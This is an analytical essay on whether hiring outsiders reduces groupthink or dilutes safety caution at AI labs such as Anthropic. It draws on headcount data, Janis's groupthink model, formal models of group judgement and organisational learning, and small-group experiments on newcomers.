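# Do outsider hires counter groupthink at safety-focused AI labs?

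## The dispute and the companies it concerns

The founders of several companies that build the most capable AI systems believed that such systems could cause a catastrophe, and they recruited their first colleagues largely from people who shared that belief. These companies now employ thousands, and their newer staff include engineers, salespeople and managers from industries where AI risk was not part of the job.

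People who follow these companies disagree about how the newcomers affect them. Some fear that the new staff will make the companies less cautious. Others expect them to correct the blind spots of a like-minded founding group and to bring working habits from industries with long experience of running complex systems. Those who welcome the newcomers often cite groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a drive to agree that keeps a group from appraising the alternatives realistically.

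### Three separate claims

An outsider hire, or outsider for short, is a person who joins a lab with no earlier public or professional commitment to reducing AI risk, usually from another industry. The founding cohort is the lab's founders and early staff, who largely shared beliefs, networks and former employers. Arguments about the effect of outsiders on the founding cohort's company tend to run three claims together:

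1. Outsiders improve judgement. They notice mistakes that the founding cohort would make in unison, and the lab decides better as a result.
2. Outsiders bring operational skill. They know the routines that keep complex systems dependable, such as change control, access limits, incident review and on-call duty.
3. Outsiders weaken caution. As people who do not share the founders' worry become a larger part of the staff, the lab grows less willing to pay for safety with time, money or market share.

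Any combination of these claims can be true. Suppose a lab hires a team that used to run payment systems at a bank. The team might cut outages and close security holes, but keep quiet when researchers debate whether a new model is safe to release, and raise no objection when a product deadline shortens testing. The hires would then have added skill to the lab, left its judgement unchanged and weakened its caution. Each claim also needs different evidence. A fall in outages is evidence about operational skill, but poor evidence about whether the lab would recognise a dangerous model.

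Outsiders can also differ from the founding cohort in function, values or both. Functional diversity means differences in professional training and work experience. Value diversity means differences in what people think the organisation is for and what it should give up to achieve it. A machine-learning researcher from an advertising company may share the founders' training but not their worry about AI risk, so he adds value diversity but very little functional diversity. A hospital-software engineer who has never thought much about AI risk adds both. A reactor-safety engineer who has campaigned about AI risk for years adds functional diversity but shares the founders' values, and her record means she does not count as an outsider.

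Her case matters because people who hope outsiders will bring operational skill want functional diversity, while people who fear a loss of caution are worried about value diversity. A lab that could find enough people like her could gain the skill without the risk. There are probably not thousands of them, which is one reason labs use culture interviews to test whether candidates fit the company's mission and values.

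The definition of an outsider is based on a person's record, because private beliefs are hard to observe. Some outsiders have privately worried about AI for years before they join, and others change their minds after they arrive.

### The companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the sharpest contrast between a like-minded founding cohort and a large new workforce. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei had clashed personally with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy specialists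 who work on preventing serious harm from AI. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose followers try to do the most good using evidence and reason, and came to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks.

The founders have kept formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A holding company whose initial members are the seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders receive shares that carry votes only on limited matters. Newcomers therefore cannot vote out the founders' priorities, and any effect they have on the company's caution comes through their daily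 work, in what they test, what they report upward and whom they hire.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of benefiting humanity, and some of its founders had publicly warned about superhuman AI. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year. By February 2026 it had twice as many employees as Anthropic, according to Olson's Bloomberg Opinion column *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*.

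Google DeepMind grew out of a start-up founded in London in 2010. Shane Legg, a co-founder, warned about advanced AI in the company's early years. Google bought the start-up in 2014, and Olson puts Google's staff at 183,000. DeepMind can therefore borrow experienced security and reliability engineers from Google, whereas Anthropic has to recruit them.

### How much of Anthropic is new

The most reliable headcount figures for Anthropic come from its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Press reports cover the dates in between, including the organisation chart that Palazzolo keeps for the technology outlet The Information in *Anthropic*. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data firm, publishes its own quarterly series in *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, and its numbers are much higher.

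| Date | Reported headcount | Reported by | Revelio Labs' estimate for that quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | Pasricha | none |
| December 2023 | about 300 | Palazzolo | 729 |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | EconoTimes, from the filing | 1,341 |
| 5 February 2026 | about 2,000 | Olson | 4,000 |
| 18 May 2026 | about 3,000 | Palazzolo | 4,747 |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | EconoTimes, from the filing | none |

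A lower limit on the share of newcomers follows from any two of these figures. If a company grows from $N_0$ people to $N_1$ and nobody leaves, the newcomers number $N_1 - N_0$, and their share of the staff is

$$1 - \frac{N_0}{N_1}.$$

Nolan put the staff at more than 5,000 in late November 2026. Growth from 2,000 in early February means that at least 60% of the staff ($1 - 2000/5000$) had joined since then. The filing's figure of 5,300 raises the minimum to 62% and shortens the period to less than eight months. The share is higher if the company also replaced people who left.

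The least reliable number in this calculation is the 2,000, a round figure from an opinion column. Revelio Labs estimated 3,134 for the last quarter of 2025, which would lower the minimum to 41%. But its estimates seem to run high, since it put the end of 2024 at 1,341, when the company's own count was about 940. The filing alone supports a more reliable figure over a longer period. It shows that at least 82% of the people at Anthropic in September 2026 had arrived after the end of 2024.

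The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated the median tenure at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He published the estimate on 19 November, so it would mean that half the staff had joined since about mid-February. This fits the 60% figure well but adds little independent support, because Kedrosky based his estimate on the company's youth and rapid growth and had no personnel records.

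Not every newcomer is an outsider, and none of these figures separates the two. Some recruits come straight from rival labs. An analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to move to Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). Some of those engineers will have had long-standing commitments on AI risk. People hired for go-to-market roles, meaning jobs in sales and related work, are more likely to be outsiders. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found a fast increase in the leading labs' advertisements for these roles.

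Recent technical hires are also more experienced than earlier ones. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in an internal study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. The share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to a Chinese-language summary by Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, 2026). Experienced hires bring habits from other employers, which is why some people hope they will add operational skill and others fear they will make the company less cautious.

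Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgement relative to technical domain expertise. The researchers link the change to AI agents, whose hours on interactive tasks outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August 2026. Human attention has become the scarce resource, and employees spend more of their day monitoring what the agents produce. That makes good judgement more valuable to the company, but a manager who hires for it may want someone who can supervise software well, not necessarily someone who would challenge the founders' view of AI risk.

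### Janis's model of groupthink

Janis, a psychologist at Yale, wrote *Victims of Groupthink* (1972, revised 1982) to explain how able people make terrible decisions together. His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy and his advisers approved in 1961.

The model is a causal chain that begins with conditions that make groupthink likely. The main one is cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group and want to stay in it. Janis thought cohesion necessary but not sufficient. It becomes dangerous when the organisation around the group has certain faults. The group may be insulated from outside opinion or lack a settled procedure for gathering evidence and comparing options. Its leader may reveal a preference early and steer discussion towards it. Its members may have similar backgrounds and ideologies. Stress increases the risk,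 especially when an outside threat is pressing and nobody sees much hope of a better plan than the leader's. Recent failures and moral dilemmas add to the stress.

Under these conditions, Janis argued, members start to seek agreement for its own sake, and eight symptoms appear. Members feel invulnerable, and they take the group's morality for granted. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of opponents. They censor their own doubts, mistake silence for consent and pressure anyone who dissents. Some appoint themselves "mindguards", Janis's word for members who shield the group from unwelcome information.

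The last link is the quality of the decision. Janis predicted that such a group would consider few alternatives and think little about its objectives. It would neglect the risks of its preferred option and not reconsider options it had rejected early. It would also search poorly for information, favour whatever supported its plan and prepare no fallback. Such decisions can still turn out well by luck, so he claimed only that they were more likely to fail. Later researchers have had mixed success confirming the chain.

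Applied to AI labs, the model gives outsiders a narrower role than their supporters often assume. Hiring them makes the members less alike. It may also reduce insulation, and may supply missing procedures if the newcomers bring good ones. It does not stop a leader from announcing his conclusion first or relieve the stress of racing competitors. Janis was writing about small groups that make decisions together, and a lab could hire 3,000 outsiders into sales and infrastructure without changing the group of a dozen people who approve its AI releases.

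Janis's favourite example of a group avoiding groupthink was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy relied on many of the advisers who had failed him over the Bay of Pigs, but he changed how they worked. He stayed away from some meetings, had the group split up to develop rival plans, brought in outside experts and expected members to attack one another's proposals. Outsiders were part of the remedy, but they came as invited critics, and most of the core group stayed the same.

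### The best case for each side

Supporters of outsider hiring point to how much the founding cohort had in common. People who read the same essays, trusted the same friends and left the same employer will tend to make the same mistakes, and debate among them will not expose an assumption they all share. One such assumption might be that the world is safer if their own company stays at the front of the race, a belief that also suits their careers. Olson heard people close to Anthropic describe a cult-like atmosphere in which staff profess faith in Dario Amodei, who addresses them at length twice a month. She counted their unity as a commercial strength because it removes the friction that slows larger companies, but friction is also how an organisation finds out that it is wrong. An engineer who has spent fifteen years running a bank's or an airline's systems has seen confident plans fail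 and knows what to check before the next one. On this view, caution consists of routines at least as much as beliefs, so a lab with strict access controls is safer than one with more worried staff and loose controls.

Those who fear dilution argue that a careful lab needs people who will insist on caution when nobody outside is watching, even when it delays products, uses scarce computing power on tests or gives up revenue to a rival. The founding cohort would insist because they believed the danger was real, and some would have resigned over it. A person who joined for the salary or the interesting work has less reason to do so. Kedrosky argued that newer employees may hold stock at much higher prices than early ones, which would leave them more exposed if a safety delay sent the shares down. Each hire may be sensible, but newcomers soon interview the next newcomers, and the standard of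 care can slip without anyone deciding to lower it. Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. The loss may also be hard to reverse, because restoring a conviction that most of the staff never held is much harder than hiring a consultant to repair change control.

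## What models of group judgement predict about adding different people

People who expect outsiders to improve a lab's judgement are making a claim about how a group's mistakes depend on the mistakes of its members. Part of that relationship is exact mathematics. The simplest case is a group that estimates a number and takes the average. Suppose $n$ employees each estimate how many serious faults testers will find in a new model. Write $s_i$ for the estimate of employee $i$, $c$ for the average of all the estimates and $\theta$ for the true number. Then

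$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2.$$

The left side is the group's squared error. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the members, and the second is the variance of their estimates around the group's average. Page (2007), a social scientist at the University of Michigan, called this the diversity prediction theorem in *Making the Difference* and illustrated it with seven published forecasts of the 2005 NFL draft, in which American football teams take turns choosing new players. The forecasters' squared errors over the first twelve picks averaged 137.3, and the variance of their forecasts was 102.9, so the average forecast had a squared error of 34.4. The best single forecaster's was 75. The average forecast beat all seven partly by luck, because the theorem guarantees only that the group's error will be no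 larger than the average of its members' errors.

Page concluded that diversity matters just as much as individual accuracy. That is true of the formula, but hiring someone changes both terms at once. Suppose two engineers each predict 12 faults and the testers find 10. The group's squared error is 4 and its diversity is zero. A third person who guesses 24 moves the average to 16 and raises the squared error to 36, even though diversity rises to 32. If she had guessed 6, the average would have been exactly right. Any guess between 0 and 12 would have made the average more accurate, including a guess of 1, which is much further from the truth than her colleagues' guesses. She helps if her error offsets theirs, which an unusual opinion does not guarantee.

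### Errors that people share

A lab cannot know in advance which way each person will be wrong, but it can ask how often people are wrong together. Suppose that $n$ people have no systematic bias, that each person's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two people have correlation $\rho$. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same mistake. The variance of the group's average is then

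$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

The second part shrinks as the group grows. The first part stays, however many people join.

Economists' forecasts fit this formula closely. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) used data from 1968 to 2023 from an American survey of professional forecasters. It compared the error of a single forecaster with the error of the average forecast from random groups of up to 20. As the groups grew, the mean squared error levelled off at about 60% of a single forecaster's for inflation and about 80% for economic growth, which in the formula correspond to correlations of roughly 0.6 and 0.8. Groups of five to ten achieved most of this reduction.

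Now take ten insiders at a lab, each with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with every other insider. Their average has a variance of 0.64. Hiring a thousand more people like them could not bring it below 0.6. Suppose instead that the lab replaces three of the ten with outsiders who are just as accurate individually, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another and 0.1 with those of the insiders. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $10^2$:

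$$\frac{10(1) + 42(0.6) + 6(0.2) + 42(0.1)}{100} = 0.406.$$

The 42, 6 and 42 count the pairs among insiders, among outsiders and between the two groups, with each pair counted twice. The three hires cut the variance by more than a third. The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on correlation. If the correlations stayed the same, the gain would disappear only when the outsiders' typical error reached about 2.3 times an insider's.

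The gain also requires the group to use the outsiders' judgements. If the seven remaining insiders ignored them, the variance would be 0.657, slightly higher than with the original ten. Real groups can ignore outsiders in this way, which is why Phillips and colleagues' newcomer experiment is relevant.

Bias can also cancel the gain. Suppose the outsiders all lean the same way by an amount $b$, measured in standard deviations of one person's error, and the insiders have no bias. Since the outsiders are three-tenths of the group, they shift its average by $0.3b$ and add $0.09b^2$ to its expected squared error. The fall in variance was worth 0.234, so the group is worse off once $b$ exceeds

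$$\sqrt{0.234/0.09} \approx 1.6.$$

If insiders and outsiders are biased in opposite directions, their biases partly cancel. When insiders estimate half a standard deviation too high and outsiders estimate one standard deviation too low, the mixed group's bias is $0.7(0.5) - 0.3(1) = 0.05$. Its expected squared error is about 0.41, compared with 0.89 for ten insiders who share the same upward bias.

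In terms of these models, people who fear dilution in effect believe that newcomers share a large bias towards underestimating danger. People who welcome outsiders believe that the founding cohort's errors are highly correlated, or that the cohort has a bias of its own. The formulas don't show which belief is true, and they weight overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. A lab that tests for two weeks too long loses some revenue, but one that stops two weeks early might release a dangerous model. Anyone who thinks the second mistake is much worse should tolerate less bias towards complacency from outsiders than the 1.6 in the example.

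The best mix also depends on the size of the group. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* modelled forecasters of different types, with people of the same type tending to make similar errors. It found that the most accurate type should be the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors overlap least should dominate a large one. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* allowed for biased members and found that large groups can trade diversity against accuracy at a constant rate. A small committee that approves releases therefore has more reason to insist on individual accuracy than a company-wide forecast with hundreds of participants.

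### Diversity against ability

Much of a lab's work is finding good solutions, such as a way to close a security hole, and a team doing this can keep its best idea instead of averaging all of them. One might still expect the strongest individuals to make the strongest team. The philosopher Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a track coach who picks the fastest runners for a relay.

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, built a model in which this intuition fails. They placed 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem solver had a search rule made up of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) checks the solution one place ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It does the same for four places and then eleven,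 each time from its current position, and then starts again with one. It stops when none of the three steps finds a higher value. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can improve on the result.

Hong and Page ranked all the solvers by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the best solvers reached an average value of 92.56 and the random team reached 94.53. With 20 solvers per team, the gap narrowed to 93.78 against 94.72. The best solvers had similar rules and got stuck in the same places, while the random team usually included one that could get further. However, the solvers in this model differed little in ability, so choosing at random sacrificed little. In one representative run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Most employers face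 much larger differences between applicants.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain the simulation. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that for every inferior answer somebody can find an improvement, and that one solver is better than all the others. Under these assumptions, a random team drawn from a large enough pool will outperform a team of the best individuals. Page later described the result as a logical truth, and many readers took it as a mathematical argument for diverse hiring.

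*Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, by the mathematician Thompson, criticized both parts of the original paper a decade later. She gave a counterexample showing that the theorem was false as stated, because a solver could move between two equally good answers without making progress. The theorem holds if no two answers have the same value, but she argued that it then becomes trivial. Its proof needs unlimited copies of each solver. Her illustration has six distinct solvers who, by assumption, always find the best answer together. A random team of fifty will almost certainly include all six. The fifty best of 10,000 random draws will almost certainly all be copies of the top solver, and together they do no better than one copy. Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, because real job applicants do not come in identical copies.

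She reproduced the simulation but disputed the explanation. When she built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than a typical random team. In her view, the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

Critics of Thompson have answered some of this. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, cite a 2015 reply in which Page addressed the problem of ties and a 2017 defence by Kuehn of political theorists' use of the result. They also repeated the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes (sets of solutions and their values) with nine solvers per team, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. Their tests gave less support to Thompson's explanation, because teams built to cover as many different step lengths as possible clearly outperformed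 random ones. Hong and Page's measure had been a poor guide to how much of the available range of methods a team covered.

But Grim and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the kind of problem. On a random landscape, being the best solver is mostly luck. In one run, the step lengths 4 and 12 appeared in the rules of all nine top solvers, but neither appeared in any top solver's rule on the next two landscapes. Expertise should carry over to new problems of the same type, so the researchers modelled it by making the landscapes smoother, with neighbouring solutions having similar values. Success on one landscape then predicted success on another, and once the smoothing passed a certain level, the teams of top performers won. Their advantage was small, at 0.760 against 0.756 in one setting. It disappeared when solvers could choose from a much wider range of step lengths, because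 random teams then covered far more methods than the top performers. Smaller teams favoured the top performers.

This suggests that an AI lab has different reasons for hiring outsiders for operational skill than for judgement about new dangers. Change control and access limits are old problems, so an engineer hired from a bank to handle them would be useful even if she thought exactly like the lab's founders. Thinking differently is more valuable where past success is a poor guide, as it may be when a team has to imagine how an unfamiliar AI system could fail.

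The model may not support even this reading. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) repeated and analysed the simulations. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that models of this kind provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

The model also leaves out differences in values. All of Hong and Page's solvers agree on which of two solutions is better, so they all agree on what counts as an improvement. An outsider and a founder might agree on every fact, yet the outsider might want to release an AI system two weeks earlier because they disagree about how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth.

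In *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, Michelini and Osorio simulated scientists who rate the same approach by different standards. The scientists did best when they shared every approach they had tried, including those they thought worthless, because an approach that failed by one scientist's standards could meet a colleague's. Under some conditions, scientists whose standards differed moderately were more satisfied on average than scientists who all shared the same standards. This is encouraging for a research group, but the model measures success by how satisfied each scientist is by her own standards. If most of a lab's staff came to want less testing and got it, success by this measure would rise, even though people who fear that outsiders will dilute the lab's focus on safety would call that outcome a failure.

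### How an organisation absorbs newcomers

Newcomers learn how a company does things and gradually adopt its assumptions, while the company may adopt some of theirs. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models this exchange. Reality in the model consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Each of 50 employees has a right belief, a wrong belief or no belief about each fact. The organisation also has a "code" of accepted beliefs, which stands for its procedures, norms and rules. The code starts blank, and the employees' beliefs start out random.

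Two things happen in each period. Wherever an employee's belief differs from a settled belief in the code, she adopts the code's version with probability $p_1$, the socialisation rate. Meanwhile, the organisation revises the code to match the majority view among employees who are right about more facts than the code is. How readily it does so depends on a second rate, $p_2$. If the employees in this better-informed group who reject a belief in the code outnumber those who accept it by $k$, the chance of a revision is

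$$1-(1-p_2)^k.$$

With $p_2$ at 0.5, a margin of one gives a 50% chance of revision, and a margin of three gives 87.5%. Several newcomers who know the same thing are therefore more likely to change the code than a single newcomer who knows it.

Over time, the employees and the code converge until everyone believes the same things, some of them false. After that, nothing can improve, because the code changes only when someone disagrees with it. March found that slow socialisation led to more knowledge in the end, and that by far the best results came when employees adopted the code slowly and the organisation revised it quickly. Fast socialisation helps each recruit at first, since the code is usually more accurate than she is, but it removes her correct beliefs along with her mistakes. At a socialisation rate of 0.9, a belief that conflicts with the code has a 10% chance of lasting one period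 and a 0.1% chance of lasting three, compared with a 73% chance of lasting three at a rate of 0.1.

March then let employees leave at random and replaced them with recruits whose beliefs were also random. These recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but under fast socialisation, a moderate rate of turnover still made the code more accurate. Suppose the code is right about 24 of the 30 facts. A new recruit will be right about roughly ten, so at first the organisation does not learn from her. She soon adopts the code's view on almost everything. If she keeps one belief that is correct where the code is wrong, she is now right about 25 facts, and her views can change the code. A veteran may be right about 24, but they are the same 24 as in the code, so the organisation learns nothing from him.

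A recruit therefore has to learn enough of the code to be taken seriously in the organisation, while keeping what she knew before. When socialisation was slow, turnover made the code less accurate, because people left before they had learned much. When it was fast, a single intake of recruits soon lost its differences, and only a steady flow of new people supplied new ones. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* added more realistic features to the simulation and also found that a low rate of turnover reduced the harm from strong socialisation.

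Newcomers became more important when March let the facts change, giving each a 2% chance of reversing in each period. With no turnover, the code improved for a while, then decayed to no better than chance because everyone agreed on outdated beliefs. Replacing a tenth of the staff each period kept the code moderately accurate indefinitely. AI has changed a great deal since the founding cohorts formed their views, so this may be the model's best argument for hiring outsiders.

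March's model is less helpful on dilution because its assumptions largely exclude the problem. The organisation learns only from people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code, so uninformed recruits cannot change the code, however many arrive. A real lab has no such filter, because it often cannot tell who is right about a danger that has not yet appeared, and a large intake may change its habits through numbers alone. March also kept the staff at 50, so his results do not cover a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

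### The drift towards sameness

The recruits in March's model had random beliefs, and he warned that turnover would be much less useful if an organisation chose people who already agreed with its code. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in the 1980s that organisations tend to do this. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise his attraction-selection-attrition model as a cycle in which people are attracted to organisations whose members resemble them, the organisations select applicants who seem similar, and those who do not fit are more likely to leave. According to Jackson, Brett and colleagues, Schneider proposed the model because he thought psychologists relied too heavily on technology, structure and other situational features to explain behaviour at work.

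Small differences at each stage can add up, even if nobody decides to exclude dissenters. Imagine that half of all suitable engineers disagree with a lab's founders about AI risk, but only 20% of those who apply do. Suppose 80% of the applicants who agree with the founders pass the lab's interviews, compared with 40% of those who disagree. Dissenters then make up about 11% of hires. If 20% of the dissenters leave each year, compared with 10% of everyone else, the dissenters' share falls to about 8% after three years.

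The evidence for the individual stages is weaker than the logic suggests. *Do People Make the Place?* compared people who had received offers from the same two organisations and found that those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in only one of the needs measured, the need for achievement. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* re-examined data on managers, professionals and technical staff and found no relationship between similarity of personality and leaving. A later study that followed organisations over several waves, *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, noted that critical parts of the theory had remained untested. A lab that recruits around a mission may select more strongly on beliefs than an ordinary firm does on temperament, but these studies concern personality and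 provide no evidence either way.

If the drift occurs, it can undo most of the benefit in the worked example. Suppose the lab hires three people from other industries but picks those who think most like its own staff, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the insiders' errors and with one another's. The variance of the group's average then falls only from 0.64 to 0.592, about a fifth of the original gain. A culture interview need not cause this much drift. If it tests only whether candidates take AI risk seriously, the lab could still hire people whose training leads them to notice different faults, provided interviewers do not mistake an unfamiliar way of reasoning for a lack of concern.

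## Experiments on newcomers and dissent in small groups

Tests of Janis's theory of groupthink have found little support for its main condition, a cohesive group. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed studies of famous decisions and eleven laboratory studies, and concluded from both that cohesion did not strongly predict groupthink.

To create cohesion in the laboratory, researchers put friends together, told members that their personalities matched, or offered a prize to the best group. Two of these studies found that cohesion made no difference. In a third, by Leana, members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Four others gave weak or mixed results. When Mullen, Anthony and colleagues (1994) pooled nine laboratory studies, they found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. There were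 signs that cohesion harmed decisions in large groups and in groups held together by personal liking rather than by pride in the group or commitment to its task. Mullen and Copper, in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, looked at performance more broadly and found that cohesive groups did slightly better, mainly because of commitment to the task. A lab's founding cohort probably has both kinds of bond, since its members are often friends who also believe in the mission, and this evidence suggests that the friendships are more likely to be a problem.

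Leaders and procedures mattered more than cohesion. Flowers asked groups to act as school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Groups with a directive leader proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Leana found that groups tended to go along with a directive leader who stated his preference early, although members privately agreed with him less. In an experiment by Kameda and Sugimori, groups that had to reach unanimity made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. Kroon and colleagues found that groups told they would have to answer for their decision had more difficulty agreeing and took fewer risks. Tetlock and colleagues compared historical accounts of ten government decisions and likewise found that faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to its members' drive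 to agree, while cohesion was only weakly linked.

One historical study supports hiring outsiders. McCauley re-examined eight decisions by American leaders and concluded that the best predictors of groupthink were insulation from outside opinion, a leader who promoted his own solution, and similarity among the members. But eight cases is a small sample, and only two were free of groupthink. Esser's analysis of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger found all of Janis's conditions except similarity. McCauley also found that in two of his cases, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, members went along in public without being persuaded in private. He suggested that this may be more likely when members are less alike. A lab could therefore hire people who disagree with its founders and still hear only agreement in its meetings.

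Robert Baron argued in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005) that groupthink is far more common than Janis realised. In his account, people in ordinary groups censor themselves, press dissenters to conform and overestimate how much everyone agrees, even without a crisis or unusually close-knit members. He thought it was enough for members to identify with the group, sense which view it favours and feel unsure of their own judgement. Few of these ideas have been thoroughly tested. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, noted that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the 24 variables in Janis's model. If Baron is right, an engineer who arrives from a bank with little knowledge of AI risk may be especially likely to keep quiet about it, because she has good reason to doubt her own judgement.

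### A newcomer in a murder investigation

The best-known experiment on outsiders in groups is by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009), who recruited members of American fraternities and sororities, student societies that inspire strong loyalty. Three members of the same society studied interviews from a murder investigation and began discussing which suspect was guilty. About five minutes later, a fourth person from either their own society or a different one joined them. The researchers also varied how many of the original three agreed with the newcomer about the suspect, from none to two.

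Groups joined by someone from another society named the right suspect 75% of the time, compared with 54% for groups joined by one of their own. These figures come from PCMA, an association for event organisers, which took them from a book by the economist Tim Harford. The gap widened to 60% against 29% when the original members did not already know the answer. Yet the groups with an outsider thought they had worked together less well and were less confident in their answers. *Why diverse teams are smarter*, in Harvard Business Review, also reported the lower confidence.

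The improvement in accuracy came largely from the original members. According to Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the 'socially distinct' outsider* (2009), the outsiders did not necessarily know anything new, ask harder questions or hold out for a different answer. Members who agreed with an outsider risked seeming disloyal to their friends, so they took more trouble to explain their reasons. The others also worked harder to resolve the awkward disagreement. In an earlier version of the study, *The Pain is Worth the Gain*, members who sided with a newcomer from their own society felt reassured but performed worse than those who did not. Phillips told Scientific American's *For Best Results, Mix It Up* that the discomfort of having an outsider in the group makes people work to understand one another's perspectives. The magazine reported that the benefit was greatest when the newcomer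 agreed with some of the group but not all of it.

Other experiments have found the same change in people who were already in the majority. In Sommers (2006), white mock jurors in the trial of a Black defendant mentioned more case facts and made fewer factual errors on racially mixed juries than on all-white ones. In *Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity*, Gaither, Apfelbaum and colleagues placed white participants with three actors who kept endorsing clearly weaker college applicants. The participants went along with the actors less often when the group was racially mixed. The effect can begin before people meet. In *Social category diversity promotes pre-meeting elaboration*, Loyd, Wang and Lount told people that their future partner in a task disagreed with them. People prepared more thoroughly if the partner came from a different social group, and these mixed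 pairs then made better decisions.

This result is encouraging for a lab, but it is unrelated to the usual reasons for hiring outsiders. A student from another fraternity has no special training, so the experiment offers no evidence that a hospital engineer's experience improves a group's judgement. It suggests that she might help simply because she is unfamiliar. That benefit could fade once her colleagues know her well, and the experiment was too short to test this.

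It also had no groups without a newcomer, so it cannot show whether the outsiders improved judgement or the insiders made it worse. Apfelbaum, Phillips and Richeson argued that researchers too readily credit such differences to diversity when homogeneity may be causing harm. *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles* (McCarter and Sheremeta, 2013) did include groups without newcomers, in an experiment with 192 students on a different kind of task. Each of four players chose how much effort to make, and the lowest effort in the group limited what everyone could earn. Replacing two of the four players reduced trust and performance. Telling the players about one another's records lessened the damage, but only if both old and new members had the information. Access control at a lab is a little like this game, because one careless employee can undo everyone else's precautions. A newcomer may therefore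 improve a discussion but still make a shared routine less reliable for a while.

Outsiders also seem to add little when people never talk to one another. *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (Wadley, 2018) describes University of Michigan research that used surveys and simulations to combine individual predictions. Small crowds were more accurate than single people, but their demographic mix mattered much less. This is what one would expect if the gain in the murder mystery came from how people behaved towards an outsider. A lab that collects anonymous forecasts from all its staff would get no such gain, although it could still benefit if people from different professions make different mistakes.

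### Facts that only one person knows

Supporters of outsider hiring usually hope the newcomer's knowledge will inform the group's decision. Psychologists study this with a design called a hidden profile, in which the facts that point to the right answer are split among the members. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a simple example with five pieces of evidence. Three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All of them know two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each person sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so all three would vote guilty. Yet together they have three reasons to acquit and only two to convict. Combining their opinions cannot correct the mistake because they all make it, so they have to exchange the facts.

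Groups are bad at using information that only some members have. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had all of them. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) describes another meta-analysis, of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, which found that groups spent most of their time on information that all the members already had.

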